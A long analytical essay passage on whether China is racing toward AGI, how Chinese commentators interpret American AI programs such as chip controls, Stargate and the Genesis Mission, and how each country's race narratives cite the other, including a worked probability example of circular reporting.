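Opinion has changed most about whether Chinese labs are trying to build AGI, much less about whether the state is, and least about whether China seeks dominance. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Graylin still called it a serious misunderstanding to assume that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down. Beijing's rejection of a slowdown in September makes his confidence hard to share, although Beijing was responding to American calls for restraint, not to an actual American slowdown.

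The belief that Beijing wants superintelligence in order to rule others depends heavily on what Americans think the technology would do. Sheehan cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that a Chinese superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave the United States permanently subservient. Sheehan says nuclear specialists find this hard to accept. Even if Bessent is right about the technology, that isn't evidence that Chinese leaders expect or want the same outcome. Their wish to lead the world in AI is well documented, but they could want that without believing in a weapon that ends all competition.

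### What would help to settle it

Most of the evidence so far would look much the same whether China mainly wanted AI throughout its economy or was driving toward AGI. Evidence about choices that China would probably make differently depending on its goal would be more useful.

| What to observe | If Beijing mainly wants wide use | If Beijing is driving toward AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The best chips | Many labs, cloud services and industries share them | Officials reserve them for one or two labs |
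| The AGI track in the Five-Year Plan | It remains a set of research grants | It gains a central office, a large budget and deadlines |
| How officials judge success | By adoption and productivity | By progress toward a general system |
| The strongest models | Labs sell them or publish the weights | Labs keep them for their own AI research |

Chip allocation is probably the best of these indicators, because reserving scarce hardware for one lab would hurt everyone else AI Plus is supposed to help. The indicator in the last row, a company keeping its best model private, is weaker. American and Chinese companies alike might do that because the model is dangerous or too expensive to offer.

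None of these observations would show that China wants dominance. Chinese military plans that relied on superintelligence to disarm an enemy would be much better evidence, but outsiders are unlikely to see them. Washington might learn more by offering to accept limits on both countries, enforced by inspections. A country that is behind has good reason to accept such limits, since it could otherwise expect to lose. If Beijing refused equal terms, that would suggest it hoped to win, although it might also refuse because it feared letting foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

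DigiChina's contributors noted media reports that China might restrict access to some of its open-source models. Which models it restricts could soon offer partial evidence of whether it is trying to build AGI. If officials restricted only models that could help with cyberattacks or weapons, safety would be a plausible explanation. If they restricted every leading model while directing more chips to the labs that made them, the case for a state drive toward AGI would be considerably stronger.

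## How Chinese analysts read American AI programs

Chinese analysts trying to judge whether the United States is pushing toward AGI have more official statements to go on than American analysts studying China. A commission created by Congress has openly called for a race to AGI, and a president has compared a federal AI program to building the atomic bomb. Chinese experts still disagree about what this means. Some see a plan to hold China back, while others see a bubble, a slogan, or a sensible science policy that China had already adopted.

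Chinese analysts' opinions do not all carry the same weight. A minister who signs an article in an official magazine is close to stating policy. A scholar at a state institute who writes in English may be telling Americans what Beijing wants them to hear, and a contributor to a Hong Kong newspaper may be expressing only a personal view. Articles in Chinese for Chinese readers are often more revealing, although they are subject to censorship.

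### Chip controls and the fear of containment

American officials said they imposed the export controls of October 2022 to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. They called the approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a small number of technologies. But three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Chinese readers had good reason to think that the United States wanted to slow down China as a whole, not only its military.

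Zhang Xin wrote in *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, a 2025 opinion article in the Chinese edition of the Global Times, that a few Western countries were using a technology blockade and a "small yard, high fence" to contain the development of others. The Global Times belongs to the People's Daily and is more nationalistic than its parent, so its tone can be a poor guide to what officials think. But China's leader, Xi Jinping, said much the same in July 2026, when he told an AI conference that countries should together oppose overstretching the idea of national security in AI and placing one country's security above that of others, according to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). His second complaint is a fair description of the security dilemma from the viewpoint of a country that feels threatened by another's security measures.

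Xiao Qian makes a more measured criticism in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The center has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington and does research for Chinese ministries. Its scholars know both capitals well, but they also favor dialogue. Xiao, the center's deputy director, accepts that no country wants to fall behind in AI, but objects that American policy has moved from "innovation governance" to "strategic competition", and that export controls, investment limits and alliances have become matters of national security. Xiao argues that if each side treats every breakthrough by the other as its own loss, cooperation on safety will become politically impossible just when both need it.

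Steve Hsu, an American physicist who visited Beijing and Shanghai in 2024, heard a more optimistic view. Many people told him the controls had only helped Chinese companies, according to the part of his account reproduced in a forum thread, *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*. Hsu describes the result as "a coalescence of effort" that sped up the domestic chip industry. He also thought the Biden administration had imposed the controls because it believed AGI was so close that even a short delay would leave China permanently behind. The people he met included investors and technologists, who had obvious reasons to say the controls had failed.

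Washington's partial loosening of the controls did little to calm these suspicions. When the Trump administration allowed sales of a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, to resume in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported the next month that Chinese leaders had found his remarks insulting and that regulators had begun to discourage purchases. The requirement for official approval to buy the better H200 chip fits the same pattern. Lutnick was probably trying to reassure Americans that the sales were not a gift to China, but he gave Beijing a reason to see the concession as an attempt to keep China dependent on American technology.

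### The commission's Manhattan Project

In the first recommendation of its November 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that determines which orders American suppliers must fill first.

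Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who later worked on the White House's AI plan, described the effects of a DX rating in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*. The rating would not let the government seize private property, but it would give the government first claim on every AI chip Nvidia sold, and on electrical transformers and anything else the project needed. Ball thought this came close to command over whatever economic resources officials considered necessary to win the race.

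The commission offered almost no justification for such a large step. Its 793-page report has 344 endnotes, but Obsolete found that it mentions AGI only in the parts that recommend racing to build it. A chapter on technological competition with China covers AI in some detail but does not argue that Beijing is trying to build AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The report also refers to a nonexistent product called "ChatGPT-3" and describes OpenAI as an AI model. Its definition of AGI is unclear, since it covers systems "as good as" people but also requires them to outdo the sharpest human minds at every task. Ball suspected that some of the commissioners had inserted the recommendation to test how people would react.

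Two commissioners defended the proposal in an interview with Axios in February 2025. Michael Kuiken, who had proposed it, said everyone was heading toward AGI and the United States had to get there first. He acknowledged risks, but said he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to find out that China was ahead. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, was more worried about complacency than about a lack of regulation.

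DeepSeek had just given some support to Kuiken's point about surprise. But Kuiken was recommending action without evidence of a Chinese crash program, and neither commissioner mentioned in the published interview how China might respond. Eric Schmidt, who had spent years urging Washington to answer China's AI plans, did consider China's response when he joined Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang in opposing a Manhattan Project for AGI in March 2025. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* quotes their objection that such a project assumes "rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance".

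Some of the commission's critics also relied on weak evidence. Gwern, a pseudonymous American writer, replied to Obsolete's article with a summary of Hsu's trip, saying that China had no Manhattan Project, no interest in an AI arms race, and a plan to let the Americans go first. According to the forum thread, Hsu had actually described national plans to build data centers, make the chips for them and supply the power, and had reported confidence that China would not fall far behind "in the race for AGI or ASI". Hsu's account does not support Helberg's claim of a race, but it suggests China was much less relaxed about AI than Gwern's summary implied.

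### Stargate and the Action Plan as a single strategy

On January 21, 2025, the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a company that intended to spend $500 billion of private money over four years on data centers for OpenAI. OpenAI said the project would create jobs, secure American leadership in AI and help protect the national security of the United States and its allies. Six months later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, in which it described a race for global dominance and promised faster permits for data centers and more exports of American AI.

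Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, writes in the Tsinghua collection that these steps are parts of one long effort. He traces American planning for AGI from a 2016 Obama administration report through Trump's first term. He then cites a January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure, which he says relied mainly on Stargate, and the Action Plan, which he thinks combined investment with export controls to keep China a generation behind. He calls the result a "model-centered path", on which the United States treats AGI as the ultimate goal and concentrates its resources on ever stronger models.

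Lu's account makes American policy look more coordinated than it was. Joe Biden signed the January 2025 order a week before Stargate was announced, and Trump revoked it in July. The 2016 report had advised that long-term worries about superintelligent general AI should have little effect on current policy, so it is hard to read as the start of a drive for AGI. Lu treats two rival administrations and a private company as a single planner, much as Americans treated China's State Council, its ministries and its technology firms.

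Lu is right about some of the pattern. Biden and Trump both wanted larger data centers on American soil, and both used export controls to stay ahead. The companies do name AGI as their goal, and the president hosted their announcement. Lu considers the American and Chinese approaches rational choices by countries with different institutions. He thinks the American approach may produce faster breakthroughs but could get stuck if its favored technical route fails. He says China is on a "general infrastructure path" that spreads AI through the economy, and that its strategy documents do not clearly name AGI. That last claim is hard to reconcile with Zilan Qian's finding that the new Five-Year Plan lists AGI separately.

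### Genesis and the comparison with the bomb

Trump signed the order for the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine the government's scientific data, its national laboratories' supercomputers and automated experiments into one platform, and to use that platform to apply AI to problems such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. It calls the effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

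Zhang Zhipeng, in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, takes the comparison as a sign of American weakness. In the 1940s the government seized the land, hired the scientists and controlled the patents. Under Trump's Genesis Mission, it would have to ask companies for access to their data and technology, so Zhang calls Washington a tenant where it used to be the owner. Amazon's promise of up to $50 billion in AI and computing infrastructure for government customers is consistent with this view. Zhang also counts six uses of the phrase "subject to available appropriations" and concludes that the mission has no guaranteed money. But such phrases are routine in executive orders, because only Congress can provide the money. The article appeared in the opinion pages of the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper owned by Alibaba, so it is weak evidence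 of what Beijing thinks.

Li Yan directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at CICIR, the think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. In *America's Genesis Mission* (2025), Li writes that the Genesis Mission order names no country but is clearly aimed at China, and that Washington has realized that chip embargoes and the spending of a few large companies are not enough. Li rejects the comparison with the Manhattan Project because that project solved a specific set of physics and engineering problems in secret, while AI depends on data, algorithms and computing power that many people keep improving in the open. Li also doubts that a central platform can control where discoveries come from, and lists practical obstacles, including Trump's cuts to research funding and an aging power grid.

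Li's article appeared on China-US Focus, a Hong Kong website that publishes in English for American readers, among others. An institute close to Chinese intelligence might want those readers to believe that a crash program would fail. But the same idea appears in Chinese. Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a cybersecurity meeting in January 2026 that AI competition was a marathon with a blurred finish line. He said the country that spread AI most efficiently would win, whoever made the breakthroughs (Ma 2026, *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*, Global Times). A government that agreed with Wu would have little reason to answer an American crash program with its own.

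Genesis also appeals to some Chinese experts. Li says it "makes sense" to combine national resources and use AI for science, and calls this the piece American strategy had been missing. China already had a similar policy in its AI Plus blueprint of August 2025, which covers six fields. The first is science and technology, including foundation models for scientific research and automated research and development. Some Americans thought China had copied the United States instead. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that China learned from the bomb project to develop talent and fund research steadily. This idea of a Manhattan Project is much less alarming than the commission's.

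### The spending boom and the new name

American companies have spent far more on AI than Genesis is likely to receive. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together, the four planned to spend as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Not all of it goes to AI, and the companies expect most of it to earn money from customers.

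The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao considers American AI spending a poor investment. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) summarizes an article that Jiang wrote for a Chinese policy journal soon after Trump's renaming order. Jiang argues that the spending has made data center operators and software developers more productive but has done little for other industries, and that a new name will not fix this. Jiang also claims that current models can do only repetitive tasks that people can write down as rules, such as editing documents and summarizing meetings. That claim was badly out of date by October 2026. Jiang is more persuasive about factories, where much of what skilled workers know is hard to put into words. This argument leads Jiang to prefer China's AI Plus.

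An analyst who thinks American AI spending is a bubble has no reason to recommend that China match it. Others think talk of a race helps fund that spending. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), Edemilson Paraná, a foreign contributor to the state-run weekly Beijing Review, notes that American companies cite competition with China when they ask for data centers, energy and lighter regulation. He also grants that the rivalry is real. Beijing Review exists to explain China to foreigners, so his article shows what its editors were willing to print the week after Xi visited Washington, not necessarily what officials believe.

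The renaming order could cause more confusion in China than in the United States. Chinese has no capital letters or spaces between words, so "Super Intelligence" and "superintelligence" would both normally become *chaoji zhineng*. Specialists will know about the order, but people who read only a translated summary or headline may not.

### Chen Yixin's essay

Chen Yixin's essay of September 13, 2026, carries more weight than any of these articles, because he runs the ministry that watches the United States. He published it in China Cyberspace, a magazine managed by China's internet regulator. Most of his concerns are about what foreigners could do to China with AI, and deepfakes and influence operations worry him most. According to *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, he fears "cognitive warfare" by "hostile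 forces" and thinks AI could help foreign intelligence agencies collect state data and trade secrets.

Chen also warns that countries with an advantage in AI may cite national security to restrict technology, "monopolize" industry standards and build closed-source ecosystems. This description fits American policy and American labs. The essay appeared a day after Amodei called for slower AI development, but Chen does not mention that proposal.

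His opening line differs between versions. In the Chinese text published by Caixin, a business news outlet, AI is the *zhu zhanchang* (literally "main battlefield") of global technological competition and a new *saidao* ("racetrack") for strategic rivalry between great powers. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translates both words as "arena". China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), written for foreigners, has only "a key area of global technological competition". Both Chinese words are common in speeches about business and policy, so the literal translation sounds more warlike than Chen probably intended. Still, the official English version is less combative than the original.

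Chen had been blunter in *Qiushi* in April. Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists six kinds of threat he identified, among them "hegemonic coercion", espionage and the technology contest between great powers. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reports that he singled out the military uses of AI. Trivium thought that the war the United States and Israel began against Iran in February had badly frightened Beijing. If so, American AI in a real war may have worried Chen more than any announcement about AGI. It is also his job to look for threats, and a commerce or science minister might have written a calmer essay.

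### Did any American move bring a matching Chinese one?

Both countries announce something about AI almost every month, so a Chinese step that follows an American one may be unrelated to it. For example, DeepSeek released R1 the day before Stargate's launch, and neither could have been a reply to the other. Four American moves have a plausible Chinese counterpart.

| American move | Nearest Chinese step | Reason to doubt that one caused the other |
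|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | A faster push for Chinese chips | China set up its national chip fund in 2014 |
| Stargate, January 2025 | Bank of China's pledge, two days later, of 1 trillion yuan for AI companies over five years | A state bank would need longer than two days to prepare it |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | AI Plus blueprint, August 2025 | Beijing had announced AI Plus in March 2024 |
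| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | A state program of AI for science | It was already in the August blueprint |

The wording of Chinese policy has also been steady. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo that China should mobilize resources nationwide, rely on itself and put applications first, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). Chen repeated all three points in nearly the same words 17 months later, after the Action Plan, Genesis and most of the spending boom. Chen had already urged greater self-reliance and better defenses against sanctions in *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook* (2024), before Stargate existed. Beijing launched China's national network of computing hubs in February 2022, eight months before the chip controls.

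The export controls are the best evidence that China reacts to American actions. China wanted its own chips long before 2022, but Chinese companies that could buy from Nvidia had little reason to put up with worse domestic ones. Hsu's sources thought the embargo forced them to cooperate, and the timing fits. But this is only partly a spiral, because a company that loses its supplier looks for another one whether or not its government is afraid. In Richardson's equations, the embargo would mostly raise h, the term for China's own reasons for effort.

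China's behavior after the controls loosened is therefore more informative. When Chinese companies could buy from Nvidia again, officials discouraged purchases of the H20 and required approval for the H200. This suggests that China was not making its own chips only because it couldn't buy better ones, and that it still feared dependence, a fear the earlier controls had done a lot to create. It could also be ordinary protectionism, and China is still far from independent of American suppliers. ChinaTechNews reported in October 2026 that Tencent had secured a $7 billion cloud deal with Oracle, one of Stargate's founders, for access to AI chips.

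None of this amounts to a crash AGI program in response. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, asked people during a two-week trip to China what might make the country take AGI seriously. Most said they did not know. One suggestion was that a prominent, state-led American project would do so fastest, especially if its stated goal was American dominance. Todd concluded that a Manhattan Project for AGI could easily defeat its own purpose, and that a government that wanted to keep its lead would do better to stay quiet, or would need much stricter export controls if it went ahead.

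One suggestion from a short trip is weak evidence, and events have not really tested it. Congress had not built the commission's project by December 2026. Li and Zhang did not accept that Genesis was a Manhattan Project, and its stated purpose was scientific research. The closest thing to a response came in March 2026, about four months after Genesis, when China adopted a Five-Year Plan that gave AGI a separate place. But China's main science funding agency had already issued a guide for AGI research in 2025, so planners did not need to get the idea from Genesis.

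Chinese leaders may also have stayed calm because they did not expect AGI soon. Helen Toner, a specialist on China and AI at Georgetown University, told Robert Wiblin in late 2025 that she saw little evidence they shared Silicon Valley's conviction that it was imminent. Stargate would look like an expensive cloud computing business to someone who doubted AGI was near. A reader of *Qiushi* who took seriously the journal's November 2026 warning about an "intelligence explosion" would see it very differently, so Beijing's calm reaction to earlier programs is a poor guide to how it would react to the next one.

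Qi Haotian of Peking University doubts that fear alone drives the two countries, at least in military AI. Writing in the Tsinghua collection, he describes a spiral in which each side takes the other's new systems as pressure and spends more to catch up, until both may have "won the race but lost security". But he denies that this is a security dilemma. He considers it more dangerous, because neither country is satisfied with the status quo and each hopes that new technology will change the balance in its favor. By Charles Glaser's definition, that comes close to calling both states greedy. It is striking that a Chinese scholar says this about China as well as the United States, because Chinese officials insist that their country will not take part in an AI arms race.

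## How the two countries' race stories cite each other

Much of what Americans and Chinese read about each other's AI aims is commentary on something the other country has said. This can produce a citation loop, in which each country's writers use the other's statements about a race as evidence that the race exists. In the simplest case, an American official says that the United States must beat China to AGI. A Chinese newspaper reports this as proof that Washington wants dominance, and adds that China must not fall behind. An American analyst then quotes the newspaper as proof that China is racing. Everyone involved is now more confident that there is a race, although nobody has learned anything about either country's laboratories or budgets.

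A loop can run much faster than a spiral because it requires only words, not government action. The loop that began with American reports in 2016 and ran through China's 2017 plan took years, but one in September 2026 took less than a week.

### An essay and its replies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the development of frontier models. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes his warning that everyone, Americans included, would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI. It also quotes his view that a global slowdown "will require cooperation with China", though he asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Later writers could repeat his call for cooperation, his call for restrictions, or both.

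Beijing Daily, the city's Party newspaper, responded on Sunday afternoon with *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), roughly "Targeting Chinese AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script". Amodei had written that "we must pace the frontier", and the newspaper translated "pace" as *kongzhi jiezou*, "control the pace". The translation is reasonable, but it more readily suggests Americans controlling someone else's pace. The newspaper also said the essay appeared to oppose *neijuan*, or "involution", a popular Chinese word for exhausting competition that leaves nobody better off. Amodei had said he wanted something close to that, but Beijing Daily treated it as a disguise. The newspaper also added the label "tech right", which is an odd fit for Amodei because President Trump dismissed his proposal the same day.

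Global Times published an editorial that Sunday calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. The essay did contain such provisions, but the editorial also accused Amodei of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). That accusation is hard to reconcile with his statement about cooperation. A similar interpretation had already appeared in the Chinese press in June, when Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticized an Anthropic policy paper for urging Washington to slow China down instead of talking to it.

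On Monday a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered a question about the essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. In the remarks ABC News quoted, he neither mentioned the Cold War nor refused to slow down. Western headlines made the reply sound stronger. The headline of Stan (2026) on the technology site The Next Web, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributed the newspapers' phrase to "Beijing". Rao's headline in Semafor described Beijing as rejecting American calls to slow development. Both headlines are defensible, since the state controls Global Times and Guo was plainly hostile. But Amodei had told CBS News on Sunday that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down, and anyone who saw only the headlines would think China had now refused to.

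Within hours, Chen Qingrui (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, cited reports by Reuters and Axios as evidence of American aims. Trump had said on Sunday that whoever wins AI "wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that losing the lead to China would threaten national security. Chen reported both remarks fairly and mentioned that both men wanted "guardrails". Xin Qiang, a Fudan University scholar, gave the remarks a new meaning by telling Chen that efforts to contain China were pushing safety aside. Chen also reported Amodei's wish to preserve the American lead but left out his statement that a slowdown would need China's cooperation.

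Two days later, Qi Xijia (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who said that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who refused to were both trying to contain China. If slowing down and refusing to slow down both count as signs of containment, neither is evidence of it, because Americans will always do one or the other. Some Americans reason the same way about China. They take a Chinese refusal to slow down as proof of a race, but when two Chinese scientists joined Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss international cooperation, the head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, saw a propaganda campaign. He claimed that China was running a "co-ordinated push" to stop Americans from building data centers, according to Transformer.

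It is much harder to show that the exchange changed anyone's policy. On Tuesday, after Guo's reply, Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, but he had said nearly the same on Sunday, before Guo spoke. The exchange may have made it easier for him to defend a position he already held.

### Two chains that carried less alarm

The same Chinese newspaper had handled another American warning differently a few days earlier. On September 8, Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared that AI escaping human control could destroy humanity within the decade. Global Times retold the story in Chinese, Guangming Online republished it on September 10, and Cowhig translated the opening into English the next day. The translated passage keeps the qualification that the researchers were not warning of an imminent threat, and it does not mention China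 or a race.

The headline changed more than the text. "Within the decade" became "in the future", and Anthropic's employees became American researchers, which could make them sound like representatives of their country. Chinese nouns do not usually mark the plural, so the three researchers became one "U.S. Researcher" in the English version of the headline. The Reuters report in The Straits Times mentioned two. Someone who collected only headlines and summaries might count these reports as separate warnings.

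Retelling does not always make a rival look worse. A Chinese edition of an American report moved further from the idea of a race by making cooperation more prominent. On March 30, 2026, an AI governance center at Fudan University introduced its version of a RAND study of disagreements over AGI strategy. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Yuan (2026) acknowledges "necessary editorial refinements" to the original. The introduction emphasizes RAND's point that both countries want to avoid futures in which they can no longer govern themselves. It adds that the report could help bring about "a shared future for humanity", which closely resembles one of Xi Jinping's foreign policy slogans. A Chinese reader might therefore think that RAND was closer to Beijing's position than it was.

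### Counting one report three times

On September 14, Global Times reported Chinese criticism of Amodei's essay. The report soon appeared on the People's Daily website as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The headline also included the words "hostile" and "groundless", which both came from one expert. Three days later, the Russian state outlet Sputnik recycled the report as *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). On September 24, the day Trump received Xi at the White House, Sputnik also recycled Qi's article as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). An analyst gathering foreign reactions to Amodei could count the same report three times, from outlets in two countries.

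Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting or false confirmation, and its effect can be large. Suppose an American analyst who sees a 5% chance of a Chinese crash program reads a report that there is one. If the report is as strong a sign as the chip purchase in the earlier example (80% likely if the claim is true, 30% if it is false), the chance rises to about 12%. If the analyst finds three reports and treats them as independent, the odds become

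(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.80 / 0.30)³ ≈ 1.00

which is a chance of about 50%. But if the second and third reports only repeat the first, they would have appeared whether or not it was true. Each multiplies the odds by 1, and the calculation should be

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.80 / 0.30) × 1 × 1 ≈ 0.14

which leaves the chance at about 12%. A hundred more copies would not change it.

Reporters often copy some of a story and check the rest. Let c be the probability that a later report is only a copy. The later report agrees with the first with probability c + 0.80(1 − c) if the claim is true, and c + 0.30(1 − c) if it is false.

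| Probability that each later report is a copy | Chance of a crash program after three reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 90% | 13% |
| 100% | 12% |

The mistake carries over into later judgments. If new, independent evidence of the same strength appears, an analyst who wrongly reached 50% will move to 73%, while one who correctly stayed at 12% will move to 27%. An analyst can also make the opposite mistake, dismissing three separate investigations as copies and staying at 12% when the right figure is 50%.

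Even 12% can be too high in a complete citation loop. Suppose all three reports go back to an American politician's statement that China is racing. Chinese newspapers would report that statement whether or not China had a crash program. If the politician had no evidence, the analyst should stay at 5%.

### Who promotes the story

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), a conceptual analysis, in November 2017, four months after China published its plan. They considered the dangers of race talk as well as those of an actual race, including less attention to safety and a higher risk of conflict. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation, and asked what AI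 researchers could do.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, went further in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (May 2025), which compares Western rhetoric about a race with how people in China describe AI development. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that a race for global dominance needs at least two competitors trying to win. He finds the stronger versions of the race story almost entirely in the West, where they are often used to justify policies that favor AI companies. He calls the national race a fiction "in significant regards" and thinks the race to AGI that does exist is mainly among American companies.

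"When the Chips Are Down" (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines how technology companies and their backers have used the race story. An article in Transformer, based largely on that paper, traces the story from 2017 through testimony, advertisements, lobbying, government appointments and contracts. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI warned Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI, and in 2025 took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan, citing competition with China in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

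Companies and investors have also used race talk to oppose regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill to require safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". It later joined OpenAI's Greg Brockman in launching a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might help China pull ahead. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government support. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's description of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", a date that probably comes from the State Council's 2017 plan.

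This research shows that companies used the story and often got what they asked for, but it cannot easily show how much the story helped, because the Pentagon had other reasons to buy AI. Those who told the story also wanted different things. Anthropic has used competition with China to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology abroad. Paul Triolo, who helped translate the 2017 plan, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that the controls stem partly from the idea that governments can manage AI by restricting hardware.

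Funders don't always gain money either. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, supported CSET, RAND and a program that placed AI fellows in congressional offices. This gave people worried about AGI more influence in Washington, but it differs from a company lobbying for a contract. Transformer discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder.

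### Why interested people may still be right

A company that profits from fear of China would probably warn about China whether or not the threat was real. Its warning is therefore weak evidence that the threat is real, but it is not evidence that the threat is false. Critics of such warnings have interests too. Chinese state media would like Americans to think the race is imaginary, because that would weaken the case for export controls.

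Chinese officials also describe AI as a contest. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI a "main battlefield" of global technological competition. Writers who reject the word "race" often take the rivalry for granted. The summary of China Daily's *Beyond the AI race* (2026) is about whether leading nations can turn "competition into cooperation". In Chen Qingrui's article, the Chinese analyst Ma Jihua says that the United States will not be able to constrain China's progress. These statements are good evidence of rivalry, but not that Beijing is racing to build AGI or wants to use it to dominate others.

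Calling the race a fiction could also lead people to dismiss justified warnings as American mythmaking and miss a real change in Chinese policy. The label fits a sprint between two states toward superintelligence much better than it fits their competition in chips, exports or military software. Even the claim that the sprint is fictional may go out of date. According to Transformer, Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that the story could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Since his 2025 paper, Chinese lab leaders have talked more openly about self-improving AI, and China's Five-Year Plan has listed AGI separately.

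### Whether the loop runs equally in both directions

The citation does not seem to be equal in both directions. Chinese newspapers can directly quote plenty of race talk from American presidents, congressional leaders and company heads. They often quote it accurately but change its meaning through the experts they interview. Americans who say that China is racing to AGI have far fewer Chinese statements to quote, and rely more on the 2017 plan, on headlines that attribute a newspaper's opinion to "Beijing", and on one another.

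Some Chinese statements do reach American readers. Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". In the longer passage, Liu is explaining why he keeps doing work that may soon make his own skills obsolete, although the line sounds like a confession of national intent when quoted alone. He says that other companies would build the same models if he stopped, and that he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and open to everyone. He does fear American companies, but the arms race he describes is between firms, and the headline generalizes from one engineer's post to Chinese AI as a whole.

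American talk of an AI race also has effects inside China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one person's account, but it describes an effect that would not show up in a study of American lobbying alone.

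The imbalance is easier to see in public statements than in private ones. Chinese leaders debate AI largely behind closed doors, and their officials may cite American statements to one another far more often than outsiders know. Global Times writes its English articles for foreigners, so they are a poor guide to what Chinese officials tell each other. On the public evidence, though, Washington could weaken the Chinese half of the loop by changing how its leaders talk. Beijing has less power over the American half, because Americans can keep it going by quoting other Americans.

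## When private AI firms are taken for arms of the state

In September 2026, Global Times attacked an essay by Dario Amodei as a plan to contain China. By then the Pentagon had spent six months trying to remove his company's products from its systems, which would be hard to explain if the essay were a statement of American strategy. Americans who treat every large Chinese technology company as an extension of the Party face a similar problem when Beijing punishes one of them.

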